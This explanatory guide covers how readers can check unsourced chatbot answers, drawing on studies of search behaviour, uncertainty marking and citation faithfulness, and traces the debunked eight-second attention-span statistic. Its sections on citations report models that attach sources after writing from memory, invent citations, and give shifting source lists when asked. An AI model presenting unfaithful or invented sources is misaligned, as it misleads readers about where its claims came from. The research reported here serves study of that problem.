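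The same trade-off applies to software. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a test in which automated fact-checkers split each claim into smaller facts, usually two to four, before checking it. Splitting took two to four times as much work without consistently improving accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed because splitting can also introduce noise. These results are about programs that check every piece, whereas a person who splits an answer can leave most of the pieces unchecked.

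### Which claims to check first

A reader should start with the claims that her conclusion depends on. To find them, she can ask of each claim whether she would do anything differently if it were false. The teacher wouldn't care if the goldfish comparison were wrong. The smartphone claim doesn't matter much to her either, because if students can concentrate for only a few seconds, she has the same reason to change activities whatever the cause. A head teacher considering a phone ban would check the smartphone claim first.

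The teacher does need the number to be right, and the Microsoft study is the only evidence for it in the answer, so looking for that study is a good first check. If the study doesn't exist or didn't measure attention over time, the answer contains no evidence that attention spans fell, and she can stop after a few minutes. If the study does support the number, she should look next for research on lessons, since a measurement of attention wouldn't show that frequent changes of activity help anyone learn.

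She should also consider what harm an error could do, from a failed classroom activity that wastes part of an afternoon to a wrong drug dose that kills someone. The University of Nevada, Reno tells students that a simple Google or Wikipedia search may be enough for low-stakes claims. For other claims, it suggests thinking about who would care enough to publish on the topic, then trying government websites, trusted news sources or research databases. A claim that would be dangerous if wrong should be checked even when it is beside the point, such as a remark about mixing medicines in an answer about travel.

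The next claims to check are specific details such as dates, statistics and names. Fort Lewis College advises students to verify these because AI might swap two dates or mix up two studies. In an earlier round of interviews with 12 people, Mei and colleagues found that such details often aroused suspicion and that people thought them fairly easy to verify. Both are good reasons to check them. But because details are quick to check, readers can easily spend all their time on ones that don't matter, such as a goldfish's attention span in seconds. Specificity is therefore more useful for choosing among important claims than for judging importance.

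People who use chatbots already apply some of these rules. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant said they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when it seemed illogical. The first two are sound reasons to check, but the third misses errors that seem plausible. In the U-Lens study, 13 of the 18 participants said the software had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, and one gave a person's birthplace as an example.

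### Whether uncertainty marks point to the errors

A chatbot could in principle help readers choose which claims to check by marking the parts of its answer most likely to be wrong. Software can shade words the model gave a low probability. Developers can also ask the model to rate its confidence in the whole answer or in each step of its reasoning.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested all three kinds of mark. They gave 192 Americans, none of whom worked in medicine, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. One group of 48 saw no marks, and the other three groups each saw one kind. Everyone could open links under the answer or use a search panel before deciding.

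| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Checking, compared with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 65.7% | – |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No clear change |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | Fewer searches and link clicks |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No clear change |

None of the marks made people more accurate; the differences in the third column are small enough to be chance. The shaded words were meant as a warning, but they made people agree with the AI more.

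People who saw scores for reasoning steps searched on about a third of the questions the AI got wrong and about a sixth of those it got right. The group without marks searched on about a third of all questions, so the scores seem to have reduced searches on right answers without prompting more on wrong ones. People who saw a single score also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong, while shaded words made no clear difference. In every group, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

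One reason may be that the marks were unreliable. The AI wrongly said that the drug dupilumab was approved for chronic rhinosinusitis before asthma, with an uncertainty score of 87%. It also wrongly said that deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella, but with an uncertainty score of only 42%. Villavicencio and colleagues left the scores uncorrected to reflect what current systems might show, and they chose questions that are hard to settle with a search. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was old by 2026. The experiment recorded whether people checked an answer, which is a coarser measure than whether they checked the right sentence in it.

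Mei and colleagues did look at individual statements, and their results are more encouraging. Their software, U-Lens, lists doubtful passages in order of priority and explains what might be wrong with each. Participants using it used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 when they saw only a low, medium or high label on each sentence. An explanation of what to doubt may be more useful than a colour or a percentage. However, the study had only 18 participants, aged 18 to 26. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also helped label the errors in both the training and test answers, which could make the software look better than it is.

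Marks also affect how people read unmarked text. One U-Lens participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence the software hadn't flagged. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another marking method, warns that users may assume unhighlighted text has already been checked. It adds that when a method asks a model the same question several times, its uncertainty is lowest if the model repeats the same mistake every time. A reader can reasonably use marks to add claims to her list, but a missing mark isn't a good reason to drop an important one.

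### What splitting misses

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Kalamazoo College gives the example of an answer that lists Vanuatu and Vatican City as countries whose names begin with V. Both claims are true, but the answer omits Venezuela and Vietnam. Searching for the claims in an answer won't reveal what it left out. A reader is more likely to notice omissions if she also searches for the topic itself and compares the results with the answer.

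Framing is harder to catch. Pace University notes that a search for the "pros of organic foods" returns only the positive side, and suggests searching for positives and negatives together. A chatbot can give a one-sided list for the same reason. *SoK* cites the observation that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more from it than it supports. Even if both attention spans were correct, the teacher could conclude from the goldfish comparison that her students can hardly follow a lesson, which no measurement in seconds shows.

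True claims can also give a false account when they are put in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, used a language model to rewrite summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. In one example, Mike's violence comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. Moving the outing to the front makes it look as if Amy provoked him, even though each event happened.

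They then tested whether automated checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the misleading ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect checker scores 100. FactScore, which breaks a text into small facts and checks each one, scored 50.45. The same language model scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once. These were programs working on texts designed to fool them, so the scores don't show how a person would do. But the weakness comes from checking facts separately, and a person who works down a list of claims also checks them separately. Zheng and colleagues improved on the fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events.

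A reader can similarly treat words such as "because", "caused" and "therefore" as separate claims. In the attention-span answer, "therefore" connects a statement about seconds to advice about lessons, and that connection would need evidence even if everything before it were true. After checking the parts, the teacher should reread the whole answer with her corrections in mind to see whether the advice still follows.

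## Looking for independent confirmation

After choosing a claim, the reader has to search for it. Library guides cover this step in a few lines, but it's easy to do badly. The search terms affect which pages the reader finds, and several pages that agree may all have copied the same source. In one series of experiments, people who searched for information about false news stories became more likely to believe them.

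### Wording the search

Pasting the chatbot's sentence into a search engine is the quickest way to search, but evidence from news articles suggests that it is a mistake. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, recorded what people typed into Google when they checked popular articles. One misleading article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it. Reliable publishers rarely use the phrase, so searching for it mostly finds unreliable ones.

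The same thing happened with other articles. About 9% of searches used only an article's headline or web address. For misleading articles, 77% of those searches returned at least one unreliable site in the first ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from the article itself appearing in the results, but without it the figures were still 57% and 18%.

A reader checking whether a small town rebuilt its bridge in 1931 would do better to search for the town's name and "bridge history" than for the chatbot's whole sentence. The year is a key detail, but it's also the part she is checking, and including it will favour pages that contain it. She can leave it out at first, see which year comes up, and add it only if the first search finds nothing useful.

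In the answer about attention spans, "fell" is the chatbot's conclusion, so a neutral search would omit it and use "attention span over time study". Adding the two figures to the search would mostly return pages that repeat them, which helps trace the claim but doesn't help find out whether anyone disagrees.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed 765 of the searches that Aslett's participants made about misleading articles. Searches that led to a correct verdict shared fewer words with the headline than those that led to a wrong one. People who reached the correct verdict also searched slightly more often, 1.82 times on average against 1.53, and their results came from sites with somewhat better reliability ratings.

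Those are correlations, and people who already doubted an article may have chosen different words because of their doubts. Elsweiler and colleagues therefore tested the advice on 200 Americans, who each checked one recent misleading article. Some saw a one-line tip above their search results. Among those told that people who searched in their own words had been far more successful, 55.1% recognised the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. The researchers hadn't planned a statistical test of that difference, and with about 40 people in each group it could easily be chance. In the test they had planned, none of the four tips led to significantly more reliable search results.

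Neutral words still make sense, given what happened with "engineered famine", but a one-line reminder to use them doesn't seem to be enough. Elsweiler and colleagues also point out that copying an article's words may work well if the article is accurate, but a reader with an unsourced answer doesn't yet know whether the answer is accurate.

### Choosing what to open

Readers should scan the search results before clicking, as the Stanford fact-checkers did. Digital Inquiry Group's *Teaching Click Restraint*, a set of lessons on this habit, warns that the first result isn't always the best place to start. In the TeachLab podcast episode *Joel Breakstone*, Breakstone, who directed the Stanford History Education Group, says the fact-checkers looked at the short extracts and web addresses, while many of the students and even some of the historians clicked on the first result. Rowan University's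 *Evaluating Online Sources through Lateral Reading* adds that scanning the results helps students find sources independent of the original.

Some evidence supports reading further down the search results. Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write search queries about 17 false articles, and the reliability ratings of the results tended to rise from the first position to the tenth. Before writing a query, some people in their experiment saw a tip to read all the results, and 77.8% of them recognised the misleading article. This was the highest share in any group, but the researchers didn't test this difference for significance either.

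The best page to open depends on the claim. Pace University tells students to use a source with expertise in the topic. Centre College's *Use Generative AI Effectively* suggests the US Environmental Protection Agency's website for microplastic pollution, for example, and also recommends library databases. For the bridge, the reader could try the town's archive, a local newspaper or the state's bridge records. For attention spans, she would want a database of psychology research. A source that is excellent in general can still be a poor choice for a particular claim. A national newspaper that mentions the bridge in a travel article has probably not checked when the town rebuilt it.

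She should then write down what she found. UC Santa Barbara tells students to open several reliable sources, see whether they support or refute the claim, and explain any error along with the correct information. Often a source supports only part of the claim and corrects the rest. For example, the town may have repaired the bridge in 1931 and replaced it in 1936, which would make the chatbot's sentence partly right. It helps to note exactly which words of the claim a source supports, because a page about the right bridge is easy to mistake for confirmation of the wrong date.

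### When several sources count as one

Independent confirmation is support from a source that didn't take the claim from the chatbot or from the same earlier source. Suppose the reader finds four pages about the bridge and records where each one got its information.

| Page | What it gives | Where the information came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town website | Rebuilt in 1931 | Not stated | Confirms |
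| Wikipedia article | Rebuilt in 1931 | The town website | Adds nothing |
| Travel blog | Rebuilt in 1931 | Wikipedia, almost word for word | Adds nothing |
| State bridge records | Repaired in 1931, replaced in 1936 | Engineers' reports | Changes the claim |

Three pages give 1931 as the year of the rebuilding, but they count as one source, and ten more blogs with the same date would not add another. The state records are probably more reliable, because the engineers had first-hand knowledge of the work.

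Copies of a page add little confirmation. Suppose any one page has a 10% chance of giving the wrong year. If two writers found the year independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that both give the same wrong year is even smaller. If the second writer copied the first, the second page is wrong whenever the first is, so the chance that both are wrong stays at 10%, and a hundred more copies wouldn't lower it.

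Copies often share a phrase, an oddly precise number or a spelling mistake, or they credit the same report. If a page credits no source, the reader can ask how its writer could have known. A town clerk could have looked up the bridge in the council's minutes, but a travel blogger probably read about it somewhere.

Pages written with AI are harder to recognise. If a blogger asked a chatbot about the bridge and published the reply, the page might contain the same mistake as the reader's answer, because the two chatbots may be the same product or have learned from much of the same text. AI text also appears on respectable sites. UC Santa Barbara's page describes lateral reading as consulting "trusted, independent references". Staff disclose in a note that they edited that paragraph from an answer by Perplexity, an AI search tool, but readers can't expect every site to disclose its use of AI.

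### Checking with the pages the chatbot used

A reader can also end up on the same pages the chatbot used. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at a London university while they used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in the Edge browser to look up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. Most thought Copilot runs a web search and summarises the results, which is close to how it works.

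Many of them also said they would check anything important, often with the same search engines they believed Copilot was using. Seymour and colleagues question how well that can work. If Copilot has repeated an error from a popular page, someone who searches for the same thing may find that page near the top of the results and take it as confirmation.

Going back to the same page can still show that the chatbot misread it or added something to it, but it can't show that the page itself is wrong. Copilot searches with Bing, so someone who checks on Google may see different results. A person who reads the whole list of results can also choose pages that Copilot passed over. Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that would open the user's question in a search engine. They didn't measure how often participants would have landed on the same pages, so the size of the problem is unknown.

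The interviews also suggest that many people would never get that far. In most cases, participants felt that the presence of citations was enough and saw no need to open them. One who did open a link had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. She first judged the source reliable because it seemed to belong to a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked her what the website was about, it turned out to offer training in talking to people in distress, with "thyme" as part of a memory aid. The irrelevant link made her less sure of Copilot's answer, but she still thought it was correct because it sounded logical. The participants had an average age of 25, and 17 of the 20 were women, so other groups of users may behave differently.

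Google's AI summaries make this mistake easier, because someone who leaves a chatbot to search the web may find another AI answer above the results. The Wake Forest librarians warn in ZSR Library's post that students may mistake reading these summaries for lateral reading, and that a summary often draws on the source the student is trying to check. A student who looks up an unfamiliar institute could therefore read Google's paraphrase of the institute's description of itself and believe she had found a second opinion.

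The librarians don't say how many of their students make this mistake, but it's believable because the student has opened a new tab and searched, as her teachers told her to. She can avoid it by scrolling past the summary to the ordinary results, or by opening the pages the summary links to and counting those instead. Asking a chatbot to run the search raises similar problems and some new ones.

### Experiments in which searching backfired

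The experiments by Aslett and colleagues are the main evidence that searching can do harm. In the first, they gave 3,006 Americans three popular news articles each, within 48 hours of publication, and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging whether the articles were true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. Encouraging people to search raised the share of misleading articles they rated as true from roughly 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

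Four more experiments found the same pattern. In three, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. In the last, the researchers required one group to search with Google and recorded the searches with browser software that participants installed.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change for misleading articles rated true | Change for true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Searchers and others | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
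| 2. New articles | Before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (may be chance) |
| 3. The same articles, months later | Before and after searching | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | Before and after searching | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (may be chance) |
| 5. New articles, recorded searches | Searchers and others | +10.7 points | +15 points |

The last column shows that searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, so in the first and last experiments it seems to have raised belief in general more than it improved their ability to tell true from false. If most of a chatbot's claims are right, a reader who becomes more trusting after every search will be right more often overall. But this habit is poorly suited to finding the wrong claims, which is why she is searching.

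The second experiment shows this most clearly. After searching, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as misleading changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed theirs to misleading. The before-and-after experiments compared people's answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the article again. The first and last experiments don't have that weakness.

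Low-quality search results probably explain much of the effect. In the last experiment, 38% of people who searched about misleading articles saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true articles. Searching increased belief in misleading articles among people who got unreliable sites in at least a tenth of their links. Among people who saw only highly rated sites, searching neither detectably increased that belief nor, discouragingly, reduced it. Aslett and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the results were the cause, because people's choice of search terms helped determine what they saw.

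Aslett and colleagues attribute the poor results to data voids, topics or phrases for which search engines have little reliable material. Low-quality outlets use distinctive phrases and often reuse each other's stories, so a search can return several sites that seem to agree. A hurried reader may take this for a consensus, though a reader who applied the independence test would count the sites as one source.

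The findings are limited, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. When the researchers kept only the articles with a firmer verdict, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. The experiments ran between late 2019 and late 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before Google put AI summaries above its search results. Participants also judged whole news articles that were already popular, rather than single sentences written by a chatbot.

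### Why invented details are especially exposed

Reliable publishers are unlikely to have written about something a chatbot has just made up. ChatGPT's essay on Jim Henson mentioned a drama professor, Dr. Lederer, who didn't exist. No university had a page about him, and no fact-checker had reported that he was invented. A search on a real but disputed claim, such as the claim that higher minimum wages reduce employment, will at least turn up research on both sides.

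This makes an invented detail more like an "engineered famine" than an ordinary mistake. If the reader includes it in her search, the best matches will be pages that contain the same invention, perhaps because someone published a chatbot's answer. If there are no such pages, the search engine may return the closest match it has, and a hurried student could mistake the real Richard Lederer for the professor.

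Aslett's experiments did not test how people check claims invented by a chatbot, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. The danger may be smaller in one respect. Misleading news stories spread because several outlets repeat them, whereas a newly invented claim may appear only in a single chat. A search would then find no false support, and the risk would come from results that resemble the claim without supporting it.

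A good way to check such a detail is to leave it out of the search. A biography of Henson would show that he studied elsewhere, which would also undermine the story about the professor.

Finding few sources can also mean that a subject is real but poorly covered. Centre College's librarians asked Perplexity the same question about two famous painters, and it found far more sources for Michelangelo than for the Japanese painter Sesshu Toyo.

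### Whether trained searchers do better

Supporters of lateral reading can reply that Aslett's participants were told to search but given little guidance on how to do it. They hadn't spent several lessons learning to read down the results, recognise unreliable sites and look up publishers. Aslett and colleagues accept that programmes such as Civic Online Reasoning do more than tell people to search, and they think lateral reading deserves further testing.

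Some of their own data supports the reply. People with better digital literacy were less likely to paste in a misleading article's headline or web address, and less likely to see unreliable news in their results. The Stanford fact-checkers' results also support the reply. But these comparisons are between people who already differed in skill, so they don't show that lessons would close the gap.

Teaching studies come closer. The Digital Polarization Initiative's college study and the Lincoln schools study in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* both suggest that trained students can search without being misled. Neither study shows that these students chose different search results, which is the claim in the reply, and neither repeated Aslett's comparison of people who searched with people who didn't.

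The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*. One group learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims, which is much closer to what a reader does with an unsourced answer. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, although some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, including people who had received neither lesson, and there was no longer a detectable difference between them.

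They also found no sign that either lesson backfired, even though both groups seemed to search more. That is somewhat reassuring after Aslett's results, but it doesn't show that training solves the problem, since the benefits were small and the trial didn't involve chatbot answers. Learning to search for claims made people trust reliable sources more, while learning lateral reading made them trust unreliable sources less. Since unreliable pages seem to be the main danger in a search, a reader who has learned only to search for claims should also look up the publisher of any unfamiliar page before counting it as confirmation.

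## Tracing a claim back to where it came from

A reader may find several pages that support a claim and still not know where any of them got it. The last of SIFT's four moves is to trace the claim back to its original source. When the claim comes from a chatbot, "where did this come from?" can mean two things, and advice to students often confuses them.

A reader checking a chatbot's claim may want to know which texts led the model to write it. If the chatbot didn't search the web, she usually can't find out. She may also want to know where the claim first appeared, meaning who measured the number, spoke the words or ran the study. She can often find that out in a browser without learning anything about the chatbot. For example, if a chatbot says that a small town rebuilt its bridge in 1931, the town's council minutes may still record the decision, even if nobody ever learns which training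 texts led the model to say so.

*Critiquing Your Response when Learning with AI*, a handout from Learning Development & Success at Western University in Canada, shows how easily asking a chatbot for its sources gets confused with tracing a claim to its origin. The handout adapts SIFT for chatbots, and under "trace claims" it has students ask the chatbot for links to the sources it used, then check whether the links match the information. That check is worth doing, but students are still relying on the chatbot's account of its sources, and the handout doesn't tell them to find out who first made the claim.

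### What chatbots offer when someone asks

Yang and Lackie asked five chatbots a question about China's war with Japan, then asked for sources, and then for more specific ones. Gemini named books only after the second request for sources.

Copilot listed six sources at the first request, including the US government's Lend-Lease records and the archives of the Imperial Japanese Army. At the second request it listed five, omitting both sets of records and adding a collection of military history essays. If the first list had been a record of what went into the answer, the second should have contained the same items in more detail.

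Claude refused to name sources because it couldn't identify which texts had informed its answer, and it advised against citing it in academic work. ChatGPT similarly explained that its answer drew on patterns from all its training data, not on particular documents. Yang and Lackie report that Perplexity does provide real sources. They tried only one history question, and the products may respond differently now.

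Claude's refusal fits how language models work. When a reader asks for sources after an unsourced answer, the model only predicts more text, and it is likely to produce titles that often appear in writing about the topic. One of Gemini's three books was Jonathan Spence's *The Search for Modern China*, a general history that would suit almost any question about the country's recent past. Titles given afterwards are best treated as suggested reading, once the reader has checked that the works exist.

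Developers could build models that cite their training texts, but this requires extra training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, gave each document a permanent identifier and continued a model's training so that it connected facts with those identifiers. They then trained it to cite the identifiers in its answers. A model without this training can answer a question correctly and still invent the citation.

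A chatbot may do better when asked the simpler question of whether its answer came from a document in the chat or from its training. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, put this question to four models just after each had answered a factual question. Removing or replacing the document before asking never changed what a model reported. The researchers then copied in the internal state from another run, in which the model had given the same answer after reading a different document. Every report they could test changed to match the other run.

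The models' reports therefore depend on something left over from producing the answer, not only on rereading the document. The reports may still be inaccurate, and Afendulev and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The models also could choose only between "context" and "knowledge", so even a correct choice of "knowledge" would not have identified which book the knowledge came from.

### Citations attached after the answer

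When a chatbot searches the web, the links it shows are often where it got its claims, but a model can also write a sentence from memory and then attach a page that seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It describes a citation as correct if the page supports the sentence, and as faithful only if the page also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer from memory and cite a page about Berlin that had no influence on the answer. That citation would be correct but unfaithful, and it would look the same to a reader as a faithful one.

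Some systems write the whole answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call citations from these systems unfaithful "by design". In their experiment on a system that cites as it writes, the model post-rationalised up to 57% of its citations.

That figure may be too high. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model and added a comparison that the original lacked. The model answered questions using five retrieved passages. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the article about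 Ledger was still available.

Four copied words moved the citation for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan put the Wikipedia figure at roughly one in seven, though the third set is closer to one in eleven. In another version of the test, the model cited a passage every time when it was unaltered and 79% to 90% of the time when it was altered, so the high rate isn't evidence that the alteration attracted citations. The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't directly show whether the model used the passage it cited in the first place.

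Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring that. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the altered version must have come from the passages, and one with the original from the model's memory. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Smaller changes to the dates produced lower rates in the two models they tested this way. In the four models that cited regularly, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

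Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved page overlaps with a model's training data, text written from memory can be indistinguishable from text based on the page. An automated check of whether the retrieved passages supported each claim did no better than chance at telling whether the claim came from memory or from the passages. The researchers found traces of the difference inside the model, but their method can't certify which source a particular answer used. A reader sees only the text, so has even less evidence.

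If a chatbot writes a bridge's date from memory and then links to state bridge records that give the same date, those records are good evidence for the date, even though the chatbot didn't get it from them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a page can't confirm a claim that didn't come from it, but that seems too strong for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. The main danger is that the model may have picked the page because it agreed, and passed over others that didn't. The reader can deal with that by doing her own search.

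### Matching an answer to training text

Software can sometimes search a model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares an answer with everything its OLMo models learned from, about 3.2 billion documents. In less than five seconds on average, it finds long, unusual phrases that appear word for word in both, highlights them, and shows up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could click on the phrase and open a training document that contained it. These documents often include the address of the original web page.

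A match proves that a document in the training data contains those words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the match as the cause of the answer, or as evidence or a citation for it. The model may have learned the fact from many other pages that worded it differently, and the matching page may be wrong or about a different subject. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document for each of 98 answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82.

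The lack of a match proves even less, because a model can take a fact from a page and reword it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of this on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it fell well behind a rival method because each new name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing probably breaks up matches in prose in much the same way.

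Finding the training text that caused an answer is a separate and harder problem, which researchers call fact tracing. The benchmark in *TRAK* (2023) makes it manageable by training a model on a known set of abstracts and selecting the facts it gets right only after that training. The researchers then know which abstracts could have taught the model each fact. Nobody can do this for a chatbot already trained on trillions of words, and Liu and colleagues explain that the classical methods need too much computing power at that scale.

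OLMoTrace works only when the company running the chatbot has all the training data and chooses to offer the tool. Most companies keep their data private, so a reader can't use the tool to trace an answer from ChatGPT, though she can still look for the claim's origin in other ways.

### Following a number, a quotation or a finding

To trace a number, she can search for it together with its unit and subject. Most of the pages she finds will only repeat it, but some will cite a source. She opens that source and follows the citations back until she reaches the people who did the measuring. Then she checks what they measured, on whom and when. If a page cites no source, she tries another. If a link is dead, the Internet Archive may have a copy of the page.

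A quotation is easier to search for because its wording should stay the same. A reader can search for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, leaving out the speaker's name at first because people often credit famous figures with things that others said. She should look for the book, speech or interview the quotation came from and read the sentences around it. Microsoft Canada's *Attention spans* (2015), a marketing report, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The credit reads "Nobel winner, Economics (1978)" and names no work, so a hurried reader could mistake the year of his prize for the year of the remark. The report also puts the first few words of the passage in square brackets, a sign that someone changed them, so she would need the original to know exactly what Simon wrote.

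When a chatbot gives a source for a research finding, it often links to an article about the study, which then links to the study itself. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a class exercise about a study that seemed to show that chocolate improves memory. The AI answer linked to Study Finds, a site that reports on research, which linked to the journal article. Caulfield says this pattern is very common, and that users can either follow the links or ask the chatbot for a direct one.

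Once students reach the paper, Caulfield has them check whether it is recent, whether it is a preprint or a journal article, and whether its highlights mention chocolate. The highlights don't mention chocolate, but they do mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa. A student who stopped at the news page could have confirmed that the study existed without noticing that it was about flavanols.

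Caulfield thinks tracing is the SIFT move that AI handles worst. In *Deep Background* (2025), a Teaching in Higher Ed podcast interview, he calls provenance "a little bit of a bolt on afterthought" for AI and says he can trace a historical photograph to an archive such as Getty's much faster than a chatbot can.

### The eight-second attention span

Several people have tried to trace the figures in the constructed answer, the drop in attention spans from 12 seconds to 8 that Microsoft supposedly measured.

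A search quickly turns up news stories from May 2015. In *Time*, McSpadden (2015) attributed the eight seconds to a new Microsoft study. *The Independent* also reported the fall from 12 seconds to eight, citing Microsoft's research. *Goldfish have longer attention spans than Americans*, a set of clippings on a University of Wisconsin psychology site, includes a copy of the *Independent* article with a note that the article provided no link to any study or data.

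Later writers who repeated the attention span statistic often cited each other. PolicyViz's *The Attention Span Statistic Fallacy* follows one chain from a speech coach's blog post to a book by Sally Hogshead, then to a BBC News article, and then to Microsoft. On a company's blog, a link labeled with the title of an academic paper went to a statistics website.

Everyone who followed the number past Microsoft found much the same trail.

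| Place in the trail | What it contains | Source it credits |
|---|---|---|
| News stories, 2015 | A fall from 12 to 8 seconds | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Canada's report, 2015 | 12 seconds in 2000, 8 in 2013 and 9 for a goldfish | Statistic Brain, a website |
| Statistic Brain | The same three figures | A 2008 study of web browsing, two US medical information bodies and the Associated Press |
| The 2008 study | The browsing of 25 people, without the three figures | Its own observations |
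| The medical bodies and the Associated Press | No record of the figures | – |

The browsing study came out in 2008, so it can't be the source of a figure for 2013. eLearning Industry's *Debunking The 8-Second Attention Span* confirms that the other figures aren't in the study either.

McGinty (2017), in *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish's?*, checked the remaining credited sources for the *Wall Street Journal*. A senior researcher at the US National Library of Medicine found no reference to the statistics in its publications or in those of the National Center for Biotechnology Information. The Associated Press couldn't find an article containing them. Simon Maybin of the BBC World Service made the same enquiries a few weeks later, with the same result. The library told PolicyViz that other people had already asked about the figures and that it couldn't verify them. Statistic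 Brain didn't reply to McGinty, Maybin or PolicyViz.

Nobody has found a measurement behind the number, despite asking everyone the website credits. PolicyViz concludes that the number is made up, which goes slightly further than the evidence, because an unpublished survey could exist. But a teacher has no reason to rely on such a survey if no one can say who ran it or how.

### What Microsoft measured

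Microsoft did carry out a study, but it didn't measure this number. Microsoft Canada surveyed 2,000 Canadians online in late 2014 and had them play three short games. The games tested whether people could keep responding to a pattern of letters, notice when rectangles changed direction, and switch between classifying letters and numbers. A separate part of the study used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalps of 112 people as they used different media.

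Neither part measured anyone's attention span in seconds. The researchers sorted the survey participants into three equal groups with low, medium and high scores, so a third would have been in the low group however well everyone concentrated. All the testing took place within a few months, with no earlier results to compare, so it couldn't have shown a decline since 2000. A graphic in the report gives attention span as 12 seconds and then 8, but three pages later the report rejects the idea that attention is simply how long people can concentrate.

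In the survey, 36% of the people who used social media least scored high on sustained attention, compared with 23% of those who used it most. We can't tell from this comparison whether social media weakens concentration or whether people who are easily distracted use it more.

The chatbot's claim that Microsoft scanned the brains of 2,000 people therefore mixes two groups. The 2,000 took a survey, and only 112 had their brain activity recorded. The reported decline in attention span came from neither group. Medical Xpress' *Microsoft study claims human attention span now lags behind goldfish* (2015) had already misreported the number of people surveyed as 200. A reader who saw 200 there and 2,000 in *Time* would have to open Microsoft's report to find out which was right.

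### When everyone repeats a number that nobody measured

Kirsten Adam, a doctoral student who studied memory, told McGinty that hundreds of outlets had picked up the Microsoft report. By the test for independent confirmation, they all count as one source, and that source took the number from a website that couldn't support it. A claim can be widely repeated even when it has no original source. King's College London's *Are attention spans really collapsing?* reports that half of the UK public believe the eight-second claim, and suggests that this is partly because people still repeat it so often.

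This is a particular problem with chatbots because a language model is more likely to repeat the number if it is popular, even though the training data probably also includes articles debunking it. A tool such as OLMoTrace might well find the figures in many training documents, but a long list of matches would only show how often they had been repeated.

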